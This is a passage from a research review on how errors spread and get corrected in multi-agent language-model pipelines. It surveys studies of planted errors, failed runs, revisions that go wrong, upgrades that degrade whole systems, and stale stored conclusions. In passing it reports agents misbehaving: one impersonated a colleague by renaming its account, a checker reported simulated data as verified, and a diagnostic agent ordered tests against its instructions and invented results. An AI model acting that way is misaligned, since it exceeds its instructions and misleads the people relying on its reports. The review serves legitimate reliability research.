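Even an error in a raw figure can be hard to catch if the figure is plausible. Four models checking the researcher's output for errors flagged 71% to 98% of the altered percentages but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts. A cost that is 13% too high still looks reasonable for a large company.

The decline in the table probably overstates how hard errors are to detect. The rates are shares of all 346 planted figures, including any that were no longer in the text, and a detector can't flag a figure that the writer left out. In a second pipeline, run on Gemini 2.5 Flash without any checks, only 61% of the planted figures remained at the end. Leaving out a wrong figure may be harmless, but a conclusion drawn from it may still be in the text.

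The second pipeline was also tested with checks at each handoff. A program compared the figures with reference values, marked the wrong ones and added an instruction for the next agent to use the correct values. With these checks, 16% of the planted errors survived, compared with 58% when the program checked only the final report. The paper concludes that timing matters more than method, but the final check could only report errors, not correct them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

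The paper also states that a check placed between the writer and the reviewer misses 89% of errors. That percentage comes from runs in which two earlier checks had already removed most of the errors. About 85 of the 346 wrong figures were still in the text when the third check ran, and it caught 37. If those 37 were among the 85, it caught 44% of what was left. The same calculation gives 78% for the first check and 74% for the second. Errors became harder to catch after the writer had reworked them, but a late check was still useful.

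Only one of the 266 interventions by these checks rejected a correct value. But in 87 cases, about a third, the next agent dropped the wrong figure without adopting the right one, which left a gap in the report. This happened even though the checks ran at the handoffs, before the next agent had started work.

### A chain that reduced errors

Later agents can also remove errors without outside help. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the question and everything the earlier agents had written. The researchers split each answer into individual claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning weaker support from reference facts. They also describe runs with planted errors but don't report those results separately, so the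 findings mostly concern errors the models made themselves.

In the three-agent chains, the average score for unsupported claims fell from 0.42 after the first agent to 0.27 after the third, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues tracked individual claims by matching them between successive answers.

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
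| Error kept | 21.3% |
| Error weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Error made worse | 7.3% |
| Sound claim distorted or needlessly removed | 3.8% |
| Changed in meaning | 1.6% |

The improvement depends partly on which model came last. GPT-5.3's average score matches the first agents' average to six decimal places, and Llama 3 70B's matches that of the third agents, so the main runs must always have put GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama third. In a separate comparison of different orders, the final score was 0.33 or 0.34 when GPT-5.3 came last, compared with 0.42 when it answered first. So perhaps half of the decline from 0.42 to 0.27 came from having earlier drafts to work with, and the rest from ending with a model that scored better on this measure.

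### What the 17-fold figure measures

Two widely repeated figures seem to suggest that errors spread much faster. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents working independently amplify errors 17.2-fold, while agents under a central manager amplify them 4.4-fold. Its introduction attributes the higher figure to individual mistakes that carry through to the final output.

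As defined, the two figures estimate how much extra computing work results from coordination failures, based on the amount of text the agents generate. Nobody planted an error and tracked whether it spread. In the independent arrangement, the agents exchange no messages and the software joins their separate outputs together, so the seventeenfold figure can't reflect mistakes passing from one agent to another.

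Kim and colleagues also report the failure rate of a group of agents divided by that of a single agent. This ratio was about 1.1 to 1.3, but it varied widely by task. On a Minecraft planning test, a single agent failed 43% of the time and independent agents 83%, a ratio of 1.9. On financial analysis, a single agent failed 65% of the time and a centrally managed group 37%, a ratio of 0.57. The ratio compares a group's performance with a single agent's on a given task, but it doesn't measure how far any particular error spread.

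### Records of failed runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced natural errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. They had a language model, Claude, read each record in full and identify the earliest error whose effects reached the final failure. The median error entered when the run was 18% complete. Agents then reused the error a median of five times (each reuse is called a "hop") before the failure became visible. The paper also cites a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

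The errors usually spread from one kind of stored information to another. The study distinguishes several kinds, including an agent's own beliefs and plans, its messages to other agents, its connections to tools, and outside files and services. The error stayed within one kind in 10 runs, reached two in 42, and reached three or more in 43. Often, an agent formed a mistaken belief and sent it to another agent, which then acted on it. Correcting only the belief leaves the message and the action unchanged.

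In a run from another collection, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have changed the account's name back.

In 68 of the 95 failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. Agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One checker noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated but still reported the gyms as verified.

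Noticing a problem rarely helped. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and agents replanned, retried or otherwise responded in 34. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the same underlying belief, so the problem came back in another form. Claude judged that rewinding the agent to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule was at fault, so a rewound agent would probably have failed again.

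Wang, Wen and colleagues found no successful repairs, but they studied only failed runs. A successful repair would usually have turned a failure into a success and kept the run out of the sample. They also had no humans check Claude's annotations. For 88 runs, they could compare its results with human labels of the decisive mistake, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of those runs. The two measure slightly different things, though, because an early error may become decisive only later.

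The human labels can also be misleading. In 25 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter stopped the managing agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of these runs, annotators blamed one of the other agents. Anyone who used those labels to decide what to correct would have repaired, for example, a web-browsing agent, even though the software had produced the answer.

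### Messages that arrive while agents are working

*REVISE* includes some evidence of how often a correction arrives while agents are still working, which failed runs can't show. In 657 of 5,825 sessions with people using coding agents, a later message from the user had to wait in a queue. In 118 sessions, or 2% of the total, the record shows that work continued before the agent received the message. Half of the responses that finished during the wait did so within about 5.5 seconds of the message entering the queue. One in twenty took more than 57 seconds, and the longest took 14 minutes.

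The researchers read 30 of these waiting messages closely and judged 20 to be revisions. Three affected a whole job or an unbroken chain of steps, ten affected everything after a certain point, and six seemed to leave a separate branch of the work untouched. The remaining one arrived too late for an interruption to help.

These counts show what kinds of revision exist, but not how common each kind is, because the researchers deliberately included all the rare cases. Any of the six branches that look separate may still depend on the revised item, because the records don't list what each step used. The timing data may understate the problem for pipelines, since they cover only messages from people, and an automated checker could send corrections far more often.

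### Revisions that end in a wrong answer

Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, measured what language models do with an answer that they have a chance to revise. In some tests, three copies of a model answered a question, read one another's answers and could change their own over five rounds. In others, a single model reviewed its own answer once. Nilayam and colleagues sorted the responses into four types:

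- **Boundary**: the agent keeps a right answer.
- **Inherit-propagate**: the agent keeps a wrong answer.
- **Detect-correct**: the agent replaces a wrong answer with the right one.
- **Detect-miscorrect**: the agent replaces a wrong answer with another wrong one. This type also includes the cases in which it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

"Detection" here only means that the answer changed. The change may have come from error detection, recalculation, or random variation in the output.

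In all 14 combinations of model, test and method, most revisions (53% to 94%) ended in a wrong answer. The table shows the eight combinations in which several copies of the model exchanged answers. GSM8K consists of school word problems, MATH and AIME of competition mathematics, and GPQA of graduate-level science questions.

| Model and test | Answers revised | Revisions ending wrong | Change in accuracy, in points |
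|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 11.9% | 94% | −9.0 |
| GPT-4.1, AIME | 21.0% | 84% | +8.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, MATH (hard) | 13.4% | 80% | −1.2 |
| GPT-4.1, MATH (hard) | 9.2% | 79% | −1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MATH (hard) | 3.1% | 73% | +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | 8.4% | 67% | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MATH (hard) | 1.3% | 64% | +1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPQA | 1.7% | 53% | +5.4 |

Of the two combinations with the most wrong revisions, one had the largest fall in accuracy and the other had the largest rise. This is possible because a revision lowers accuracy only if the original answer was right. Suppose a model answers 37 of 100 questions correctly and revises 21 of its wrong answers. If 18 of the revised answers are still wrong and 3 are right, then 86% of the revisions were wrong, yet accuracy has risen from 37% to 40%. GPT-4.1 started at 37% on AIME, so it had many wrong answers to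 revise and fewer right ones to lose. Nilayam and colleagues suspect that voting among the three copies also contributed to the rise, because most of the gain came in the first round of exchange.

It is less clear how often revisions replace a right answer with a wrong one. Nilayam and colleagues put the rate at under 2% of revisions, but some of their own results contradict this. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own GPQA answers, it revised 126 of about 580, and 43 of those revisions ended right. These alone would have raised accuracy by about 7 points, but accuracy fell by 2 points, so roughly 55 right answers must have been lost. Up to about 35 of those losses could be answers the scoring program couldn't read, since such answers made up less than 6% of the total. That leaves at least 20 of the 126 revisions, or 16%, that replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

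Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change accuracy, but it still causes problems for later agents in a pipeline. Suppose a checker changes the misread invoice total from 900 dollars to 1,700, when the true total is 1,900. B now has to refer the order to a manager, C's payment is 800 dollars short of the new figure, and D's monthly total rises to 41,700. When someone finds the true total, C and D have to change their results a second time.

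Models also differed greatly in how often they revised their answers. On the hard MATH questions, GPT-4.1 changed its answers about seven times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two started with similar accuracy. Replacing one reviewer with another could therefore multiply the number of changes that downstream agents have to handle without improving the reviews.

These percentages may not hold for current models. The models behind them all date from 2025 or earlier, and Nilayam and colleagues switched off Gemini's extended reasoning to match the GPT-4.1 models, which have none. A stronger model would have fewer wrong answers to revise, and accuracy changes little on easy questions. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 started at 91%, and its accuracy moved by less than a point over three rounds. *Hallucination Cascade* includes a newer model, GPT-5.3, but in the main runs GPT-5.3 always wrote first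 and the two older models revised.

The models also had no new evidence when they revised, only their own earlier answer or those of other copies of the same model. The checks in *The Hallucination Snowball* compared values with reference figures and almost never rejected a correct one. Matching a figure is much easier than solving a competition problem, so the results can't be compared directly. Still, the difference in results suggests that a corrector's access to information the first agent lacked may matter more than how carefully it reviews.

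### Planted errors, natural errors and corrections

Both kinds of study show that an error can pass through several agents even when something in the pipeline should have stopped it. Reviewers adopted the false notice that Xie and colleagues planted, and agents in the failed runs ignored most of the evidence against their errors.

The studies disagree about how often agents repair errors without help. Agents almost never dropped the planted notice, while in *Hallucination Cascade* they corrected or weakened about 55% of the claims. Much of the difference probably comes from the agents' tasks. Jamshidi and colleagues asked about well-known subjects, on which a later agent can draw on its own knowledge. No agent could know from general knowledge whether a particular company had moved its data. The misread invoice is like the notice, because B can't tell that 900 dollars is wrong unless it can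 see the invoice.

Neither kind of study measures what happens when the right value arrives after several agents have already used the wrong one. The planting experiments, including those with REPA, inserted errors into otherwise sound work. The handoff checks in *The Hallucination Snowball* supplied right values, but before the next agent had used the wrong ones. In the failed runs, nobody supplied a known right value at a known moment.

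A late correction may spread less readily than the error did. Nothing in the pipeline contradicted the planted notice, but by the time a late correction arrives, messages, calculations and reports already contain the old value. A downstream agent may treat the correction as one more piece of conflicting evidence, which agents in the failed runs usually ignored. But mistaken upstream messages can override answers that an agent would otherwise get right, so a plainly worded correction might also override wrong ones. Until someone tests this directly, anyone who changes A's figure should check D's report, not just confirm that D received the new number.

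## Experiments in which a better component makes the system worse

Changing agent A's figure from 900 to 1,900 fixes one order, but A may misread the next invoice too. A lasting correction requires changing A itself, by rewriting its instructions, giving it a stronger model or replacing it. Every later order then passes through the new A, so the correction succeeds only if the company's approvals, payments and reports improve on average.

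In conventional software, repairing one part should never make the whole less correct, because each part has a specification that settles whether its output is right for a given input. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) gives the example of a program that calculates a person's income, then the deductions, and then prints a tax return. At worst, repairing one part of such a program exposes a bug elsewhere that the old bug had hidden, such as B's addition of 1,000 dollars to make up for A's missing digit.

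Trained components have no such specification. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a good caption for a photograph, so developers train a model on examples instead. Kästner and colleagues take their main example from a captioning experiment four years earlier.

### Perfect fixes, simulated by people

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) wanted to know in advance which part of an image-captioning system was worth improving. The system had three trained parts. A detector listed the objects and activities in a picture, with a confidence score for each word. An older, statistical kind of language model then wrote 500 likely captions from those words, without access to the picture. A reranker compared the captions with the picture and chose one.

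Nushi and colleagues tested an image-captioning system on 1,000 pictures. They paid crowdworkers to correct one component's output, fed the corrected output back in, ran the remaining components as usual, and had crowdworkers rate the final captions.

| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
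| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model (odd or clumsy captions removed) | 59.3% |
| Reranker (best of its top ten captions chosen) | 73.6% |
| All three parts | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities lowered the result slightly, both alone and on top of the object fixes. The drops were 7 and 11 captions in 1,000, so they could be chance, but the captions suggest a cause. The language model often couldn't build a sensible sentence around the correct activity, and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office". In another case, the picture showed a teddy bear with glasses on a keyboard. The detector had wrongly listed a computer, and the caption put the bear on top of it. After people removed the computer from the list and raised the remaining words to full confidence, the new caption gave the glasses to a person who wasn't in the picture, because the language model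 rated a bear wearing glasses as unlikely.

Fixing the reranker helped more than fixing the detector, which the system's designers had expected to be the best part to improve. The reranker comes last, so no later part can spoil its corrections. But it can only choose among the captions it receives, and for 19% of the pictures none of the top ten was a good fit. Fixing all three parts gained 29.1 points, slightly more than the 27.5-point sum of the separate gains. On the whole, then, errors in one part limited the gains from fixing the others, and fixes that made the system worse were exceptions.

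The experiment changed the language model's input without retraining the model. Retraining it on corrected word lists might have removed the harm.

### Harm that survives retraining

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that a change can make an upstream model better on its own test but at least one downstream model worse on its own test, even after developers retrain the downstream model on the new outputs. They call such a change a self-defeating improvement.

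To explain how this can happen, they break down the downstream model's error. Let *v* be the upstream model and *w* the downstream model that developers actually trained. Let *w*† be the best conceivable downstream model for *v*'s outputs, and *w*ₕ the best one of the type the developers chose. Write ℓ for the average error on the downstream task and ℓ* for the lowest error any system could reach. Then

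ℓ(*w*, *v*) − ℓ* = [ℓ(*w*†, *v*) − ℓ*] + [ℓ(*w*ₕ, *v*) − ℓ(*w*†, *v*)] + [ℓ(*w*, *v*) − ℓ(*w*ₕ, *v*)]

The three brackets are the upstream error, the downstream approximation error and the downstream estimation error. They add up to the total error, so if a new *v* worsens performance on the downstream task, at least one of them must have grown.

Suppose one model estimates the temperature of food crates in a warehouse and a second decides which crates to reject. The second model should reject any crate below 0 or above 8 degrees.

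- Upstream error grows if the new outputs lack something the downstream task needs. Suppose the new temperature model is more precise for most crates but reports 7 degrees for everything warmer than 6. Its average error may fall, because few crates are that warm, but no second model can now tell a crate at 7 degrees from one at 12.
- Downstream approximation error grows if the downstream model is too simple to use the better outputs. Suppose the old temperature model read frozen crates as 20 degrees, and the second model can apply only one cut-off. Rejecting everything above 8 was then always right. Once the new model reads frozen crates correctly, no single cut-off catches both the frozen crates and the warm ones.
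- Downstream estimation error grows if the downstream model has too little training data. Suppose the second model can apply two cut-offs but has only six crates to learn from, none of them frozen. With the old readings it needed only the upper cut-off, which caught the frozen crates as well. With correct readings, nothing in its data shows that it needs a lower one.

When two upstream models feed a third, Wu and colleagues treat part of the upstream error as a separate compatibility error, which measures how badly the two upstream models fit together. Suppose that out of 100 crates, 20 are mouldy and another 10 are frozen. A model that recognises only mould judges 90 crates correctly, and one that recognises only frost judges 80 correctly. A third model that rejects a crate whenever either of them does gets all 100 right. If a copy of the mould model replaces the frost model, that component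 improves from 80 to 90, but the third model falls from 100 to 90. Retraining the third model can't help, because it now receives the same inputs for a frozen crate as for a good one.

### Cars and pedestrians

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on a system like one a self-driving car might use. Two side-by-side cameras photograph the road, and a model estimates how far each point shifts between the left and right images. Nearby objects shift more, so a program can convert the shifts into a three-dimensional map. Separate detectors then look for cars and pedestrians in the map.

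The old version of the first model was trained to minimise the error in distance, and the new one to minimise the error in the shift. The new version had a lower average shift error, 1.21 against 1.28. Detectors of two designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, were then trained for each version and scored by average precision, on which 100 is perfect.

| Detector | Old first model | New first model | True shifts |
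|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

Three of the four detectors got worse. The fourth held steady on this measure, but fell from 50.5 to 48.3 when Wu and colleagues scored positions as seen from above. The last column shows that a perfect first model would have greatly improved every detector, so the detectors did not depend on bad input.

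The car result probably reflects upstream error. The new model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, and most cars are far away. It seems that the new model was never better for cars and that someone had chosen the wrong measure. Checking the errors at each distance would have revealed the problem.

The objection doesn't work for pedestrians. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new model was more accurate. But the detectors were also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes had probably become noisier. When Wu and colleagues removed the distant pedestrians from the training data, switching to the new model raised Point-RCNN's score from 30.5 to 34.2 and Frustum PointNet's from 44.1 to 46.1. So the downstream developers had to change their training data as well as retrain. Even then, Point-RCNN only roughly matched the 34.4 it had scored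 with the old model and the full training data.

The drops for cars are only about a point, and all the results come from one road-image dataset. The strongest evidence is that Point-RCNN's score for pedestrians dropped by almost 7 points, and that this drop disappeared when the training data changed.

### The assumption that better parts make a better whole

Most developers of language-model systems assume the opposite, and Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, state the assumption exactly. Their method, LLMSelector, decides which language model to use for each module of a fixed system. It takes the modules in turn and gives each one the model that does that module's job best, as judged by another language model. Their proof that this finds the best combination relies on three main conditions:

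- The system's success on a task never falls when a module's own success rises.
- If one model is better than another at a module's job, it stays better whichever models the other modules use.
- Giving a module a better model never makes another module perform worse.

The third condition assumes that improving a component never makes the system worse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the second and third conditions don't always hold, but argue that the method works well anyway. On six tasks, its mixtures of models beat the best single model by 5 to 70 percentage points. These gains are good evidence for matching models to jobs but weaker evidence for the assumption, because a search can find a good combination even if some upgrades along the way would do harm. The two largest gains, of 70 and 56 points, also come from artificial puzzles in which one module finds a question in a long table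 and another answers it.

One of these puzzles shows that a necessary upgrade can appear useless when tested alone. When GPT-4o mini ran both modules, replacing it in only one brought no improvement, because the other module still failed. The system got everything right with Claude 3.5 Sonnet finding the question and Gemini 1.5 Pro answering it. A team that tested one upgrade at a time and kept only those that helped would have stayed with GPT-4o mini.

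Chen and colleagues also give an example that resembles the copied mould model. Three agents proposed answers to a factual question and three others debated them. When three different models proposed 8, 3 and −18, the debaters correctly chose 3. When GPT-4o filled every role, all three proposals were 8, so the debaters had no differing answers to compare.

### A diagnostic system built from the best agents

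Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, combined the best agent for each job into one system. They used records of 2,400 hospital patients with one of four abdominal illnesses. One agent ordered tests, a second marked laboratory values as high, normal or low, and a third made the diagnosis. They compared eight models at all three jobs on half of the cases. GPT-4o was best at ordering tests, GPT-4.1 at reading laboratory values and Gemini 2.0 Flash at diagnosis.

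On the other half, the combination of winners was right in 67.7% of cases. The best of the 25 other combinations reached 77.4%, and the best single model doing all three jobs reached 75.6%. The winning combination used Gemini for the first two jobs and GPT-4o for the diagnosis.

According to the error records, the first agent in the combination of winners stopped before ordering essential tests in 84 of 1,190 cases, compared with 23 for the best combination. The diagnosing agent tried to order tests itself, against its instructions, and made up results in 165 cases, compared with 5 for the best combination.

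Bedi and colleagues suggest that models from different companies have incompatible ways of communicating. A simpler explanation may lie in how they selected the agents. They chose the test-ordering agent with the highest ratio of coverage of the recommended kinds of test to number of tests ordered, which rewards ordering few tests. Across all the systems, this ratio had practically no correlation with diagnostic accuracy (−0.06). So the chosen agent was best by a measure that didn't matter to the diagnosis, much as the new camera model was for cars.

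The gap of almost 10 points also exaggerates the harm somewhat, because the system that the combination of winners was compared with was the best of 25 on the same cases. But the combination beat only 2 of those 25, so it was still a poor system. Bedi and colleagues didn't start from a working system and replace one agent at a time, so their result is better evidence of the risk of choosing parts separately than of the effect of a single upgrade.

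### Upgrading one agent at a time

Mao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-MAP*, tested six workflows for programming, question answering and mathematics. The workflows had 20 agents in all, each running on the small model Qwen3-8B. They replaced one agent's model at a time with each of five stronger models and kept the rest of the workflow the same. Of these 100 upgrades, 89 raised the final score, three left it unchanged and eight lowered it.

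All eight drops in score came at the step that combines several candidate answers into one. The largest was 1.4 points, or fewer than two of the 121 mathematics problems in the test. Two others amount to a single extra failure in five runs of 86 programming problems. Chance could explain most of these drops. Rewriting an agent's prompt was riskier. It lowered the score at 4 of the 20 agents, by up to a point, even though the new prompts had passed trials of the whole workflow on other questions.

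The gains were very uneven. In one question-answering workflow, a stronger model raised the score by 17.9 points on average if it wrote the answers, 1.7 if it formatted them and 0.5 if it combined them. IF-MAP tries to predict such differences before anyone pays for the upgrades:

1. It rewrites one agent's prompt in up to ten ways that keep the agent's role and output format.
2. It runs the whole workflow with each rewritten prompt and records how much the error changes.
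3. It represents each prompt as a list of numbers, so that every rewrite has a direction and a size, and divides the change in error by the size.
4. It fits a straight-line model that predicts this change from the direction. The steepness of the fitted slope is the agent's score, and the agent with the highest score gets the improvement.

Upgrading the agent with the highest score gained 12.4 points on average, compared with about 6.4 for an agent picked at random. Rewriting prompts gained 3.8 points for the agent with the highest score and 1.9 for a random one. The method needs many trials. With three rewrites per agent, the gain from upgrades fell to 6.7 points, hardly better than picking at random.

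The score measures how strongly the workflow responds to changes in an agent's prompt, but not the direction of the response. An agent whose rewrites all did damage can score as high as one whose rewrites all helped. Ignoring direction makes sense in the straight-line model, where the opposite of a harmful change should help, but there is no simple way to write the opposite of a bad prompt. IF-MAP can therefore be used to find a promising agent, but not to predict whether a particular change will hurt.

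*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that which agent matters most depends on the kind of change. In a Minecraft planning test with a managing agent, a few agents appeared to matter far more than the rest when agents were removed, but importance was spread much more evenly when agents' models were changed. This seems to conflict with *IF-MAP*, whose scores came from prompt rewrites but also ranked agents well for model upgrades. Perhaps the agents in *IF-MAP* were easier to rank because in several workflows one agent did most of the work.

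### Strong agents with weak partners

Upgrading one agent in a pair doesn't always help. *PEAR* (2025) tested systems in which a planner directs an executor. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the planner, the score was only about 30%, and upgrading the executor from Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash didn't help. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner and the weaker executor, the score was around 50%.

*Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that pairs of one strong and one weak agent did about as well on average as pairs of two weak ones, and sometimes worse. It attributes this to the weak agents being unable to follow the strong agents' complicated reasoning. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), where pairs of agents solved mazes together, OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 began and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In one exchange that GPT-4.1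 mini began, o3 partly copied its partner's format and stopped trying to agree on the whole map. An upgrade may therefore help more at the start of an exchange than later in it.

The clearest decline in performance after an attempted repair occurred in Yoon and Kim's retail pipeline. They added corrected examples to the prompt of the router, the module that picks the next tool. Their index of failures rose by 0.24 from a baseline of about 3.7 with GPT-4o mini, and by 0.68 with Qwen3-32B. Adding corrected examples to the prompt of the first module, which rewrites the customer's request, lowered the index by 0.19 and 0.66 respectively, although neither reduction is statistically reliable by itself.

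It is doubtful whether this was a self-defeating improvement. The index adds up the mistakes of all four modules, including the router, so it could have risen because the examples made the router worse. And Qwen3-32B, whose performance fell most, was given corrections of GPT-4o mini's mistakes rather than of its own.

### Adding a component

Adding a component, rather than correcting one, can also make a system worse. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five common additions to an agent: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection on its own work. On questions that require facts from several documents, the small model Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five over ten repetitions. Tools alone did better in eight of the ten.

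The best combination varied with the task and the model. The combination of tools, structured reasoning and reflection scored 0.43 on school mathematics problems, compared with 0.24 for all five components and 0.22 for tools alone. Adding reflection to tools lowered the 8B model's document score by 0.07 and raised the 70B version's by the same amount, although that comparison is based on one repetition. With Claude Haiku 4.5, every combination tested scored between 0.395 and 0.398.

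The experiment provides no direct evidence about repairs, because none of these additions replaced a faulty part. It does suggest that components may interfere with each other less as models get better, presumably because a strong model can ignore an unhelpful instruction that distracts a weak one.

### When a better part should help

An upgrade is most likely to help if it improves what the later parts need, which can differ within one pipeline. B only has to determine whether an order is above 1,000 dollars, while D needs the exact amount. If a new version of A halves the average error but misreads more totals close to 1,000 dollars, D's monthly figure would probably improve, but B would make more wrong decisions. An average score for A would not show this, so developers should also check A's errors near the limit.

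The later parts must also be able to use the better output. B's fixed limit works with correct totals immediately. If someone has tuned B to A's old mistakes, B needs changing at the same time as A, and the pedestrian experiment shows that the tuning data may need changing too. If several agents do the same job so that later ones can compare their answers, a replacement should also make different mistakes from the others.

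The size of the upgrade probably matters as well. Mao, Lu and colleagues replaced a small model with much stronger ones, and a large gain in ability can outweigh some mismatch with the other agents. The model that Bedi and colleagues chose to read laboratory values, GPT-4.1, had beaten Gemini by only 1.5 points, so its advantage could offset little mismatch.

These conditions can guide the choice of an upgrade, but developers still have to run the whole system to find out whether it helped. Asking a language model to predict the result can't replace that test. When Lu and colleagues asked models how the Minecraft system would perform without certain agents, the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, usually because they were too optimistic. The test also has to be large, because one percentage point on 86 tasks is less than a single task, and reliably detecting a fall of that size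 would take thousands of tasks.

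## Experiments on conclusions left stale after a fact is corrected

Replacing agent A with a better version prevents later misreadings, but it doesn't change the conclusions other agents have already drawn from earlier ones. Agents often store such conclusions and reuse them because looking up an answer takes less work than deriving it again. Correcting the original fact leaves a stored conclusion unchanged unless a record links the two.

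### Truth maintenance

According to McAllester's *Truth Maintenance* (1990), Jon Doyle's 1978 MIT master's thesis addressed this problem with a separate module for managing a problem-solving program's beliefs. Doyle called it a truth maintenance system. It stores each belief with its reasons. In the invoice example, agent B's approval would have two reasons: the total is 900 dollars, and orders up to 1,000 dollars don't need a manager. If someone withdraws the total, the approval loses a reason it needs, so the system withdraws the approval and then any belief that depended on it. A belief stays if it has another intact set of reasons.

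Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply the idea to agents' memories and distinguish withdrawing a record from deleting it. An auditor asking why the company paid only 900 dollars, for example, needs to see the old total. PACMI therefore keeps outdated records, marks them as superseded and uses them only to answer questions about the past.

The early systems received the reasons for each belief explicitly. A language model may write down only a conclusion, so someone first has to work out what that conclusion depends on.

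### The harm a stale conclusion does

Chae and colleagues avoided that difficulty by setting the rules themselves. In each of 50 episodes, an assistant monitoring a supply chain received 24 facts, such as whether a port was open, at a rate of one per step. The companies and ports had made-up names, so the language model's training data couldn't contain information about them. Six of the facts were wrong when they arrived. Twenty steps after each fact arrived, an audit checked it and replaced it if it was wrong. In the meantime, the assistant used fixed rules to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether at least two of four facts were true, and stored the answers. Later questions built on those answers.

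Chae and colleagues then asked 462 questions for which the memory still held a stale conclusion, although an audit had corrected the fact behind it. Accuracy was 0.907 with the stale conclusion in memory and 0.996 without it. Replacing it with an unrelated conclusion of the same form and length gave an accuracy of 0.991, so the loss came from the stale conclusion's content rather than from the extra text. Because every question in this set had a stale conclusion in memory, the 9-point loss is not an average over all questions.

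The harm was much greater on MemoryAgentBench, a public test that supplies a long stream of facts in which later ones override earlier ones. Its questions take several lookups. To find the birthplace of a company's founder, for example, an agent might first look up the founder and store the name, which becomes stale if a later fact names a different founder. Chae and colleagues ran two versions of the test. In one, the later fact was true, so the model's general knowledge supported the correction. In the other, the later fact was made up, and general knowledge supported the old answer. The table covers the 37 or 38 questions in each version for which the update made the stored answer wrong.

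| Later fact | Model | Accuracy if the agent stored nothing | Accuracy with the stale answer in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | GPT-5.6 Luna | 92% | 55% |
| True | DeepSeek | 97% | 76% |
| Made up | GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% | 8% |
| Made up | DeepSeek | 100% | 5% |

The models readily accepted even a made-up correction if they hadn't stored anything based on the old fact. Once they had, they almost always gave the stored answer, unless their general knowledge favoured the new one. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether a late correction reaches the final answer, though it comes from a single agent reading its own notes, not from one agent correcting another.

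### Certificates

Most of the conclusions in the supply-chain test didn't need repair. Chae and colleagues counted a conclusion as a structural descendant once for every correction to a fact it had used, directly or through other conclusions. In one setting, 682 of the 2,630 structural descendants were stale, so redoing all of them would waste about three-quarters of the work.

A more selective record can avoid much of that waste by keeping arrows only from a certificate, which is a subset of a conclusion's inputs whose values determine it regardless of the others. Suppose the rule is "A or B", where the letters now stand for facts, not agents. If A is true and B is false, the answer is yes, and A alone is a certificate. A correction to B can't change the answer, so the record needs no arrow from B. If both are true, either one is a certificate. If both are false, the answer is no, and the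 only certificate contains both, because changing either would make the answer yes. For a sum, the only certificate is the full list of inputs, so the company's monthly spending would need an arrow from every order.

Testing inputs one at a time and recording only those that would change the conclusion fails when the conclusion has more support than it needs. Suppose a rule requires at least two of four facts, and P, Q and R are true while S is false. Removing any one of P, Q or R leaves two true facts, and a change to S would only add a fourth. No single change alters the conclusion, so the record would contain no arrows. If an audit finds that P is false, the conclusion is still right. If a later audit finds that Q is also false, only R is left and the conclusion is wrong, but nothing in the record connects it to either audit.

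A record with P and Q as the certificate would have worked. After the first audit, the assistant would have rechecked the conclusion and confirmed it, with Q and R as the new certificate. After the second audit, it would have rechecked the conclusion again and changed its answer.

Chae and colleagues prove that certificates are enough if the dependencies and rules stay fixed and three conditions hold:

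- The agent computes each conclusion correctly from the inputs in its memory.
- The record for each conclusion includes at least one certificate.
- After each correction, the agent withdraws everything that a recorded path connects to the corrected fact and redoes it, working from upstream to downstream. It uses the current values of all inputs, including those missing from the record, and records a new certificate each time.

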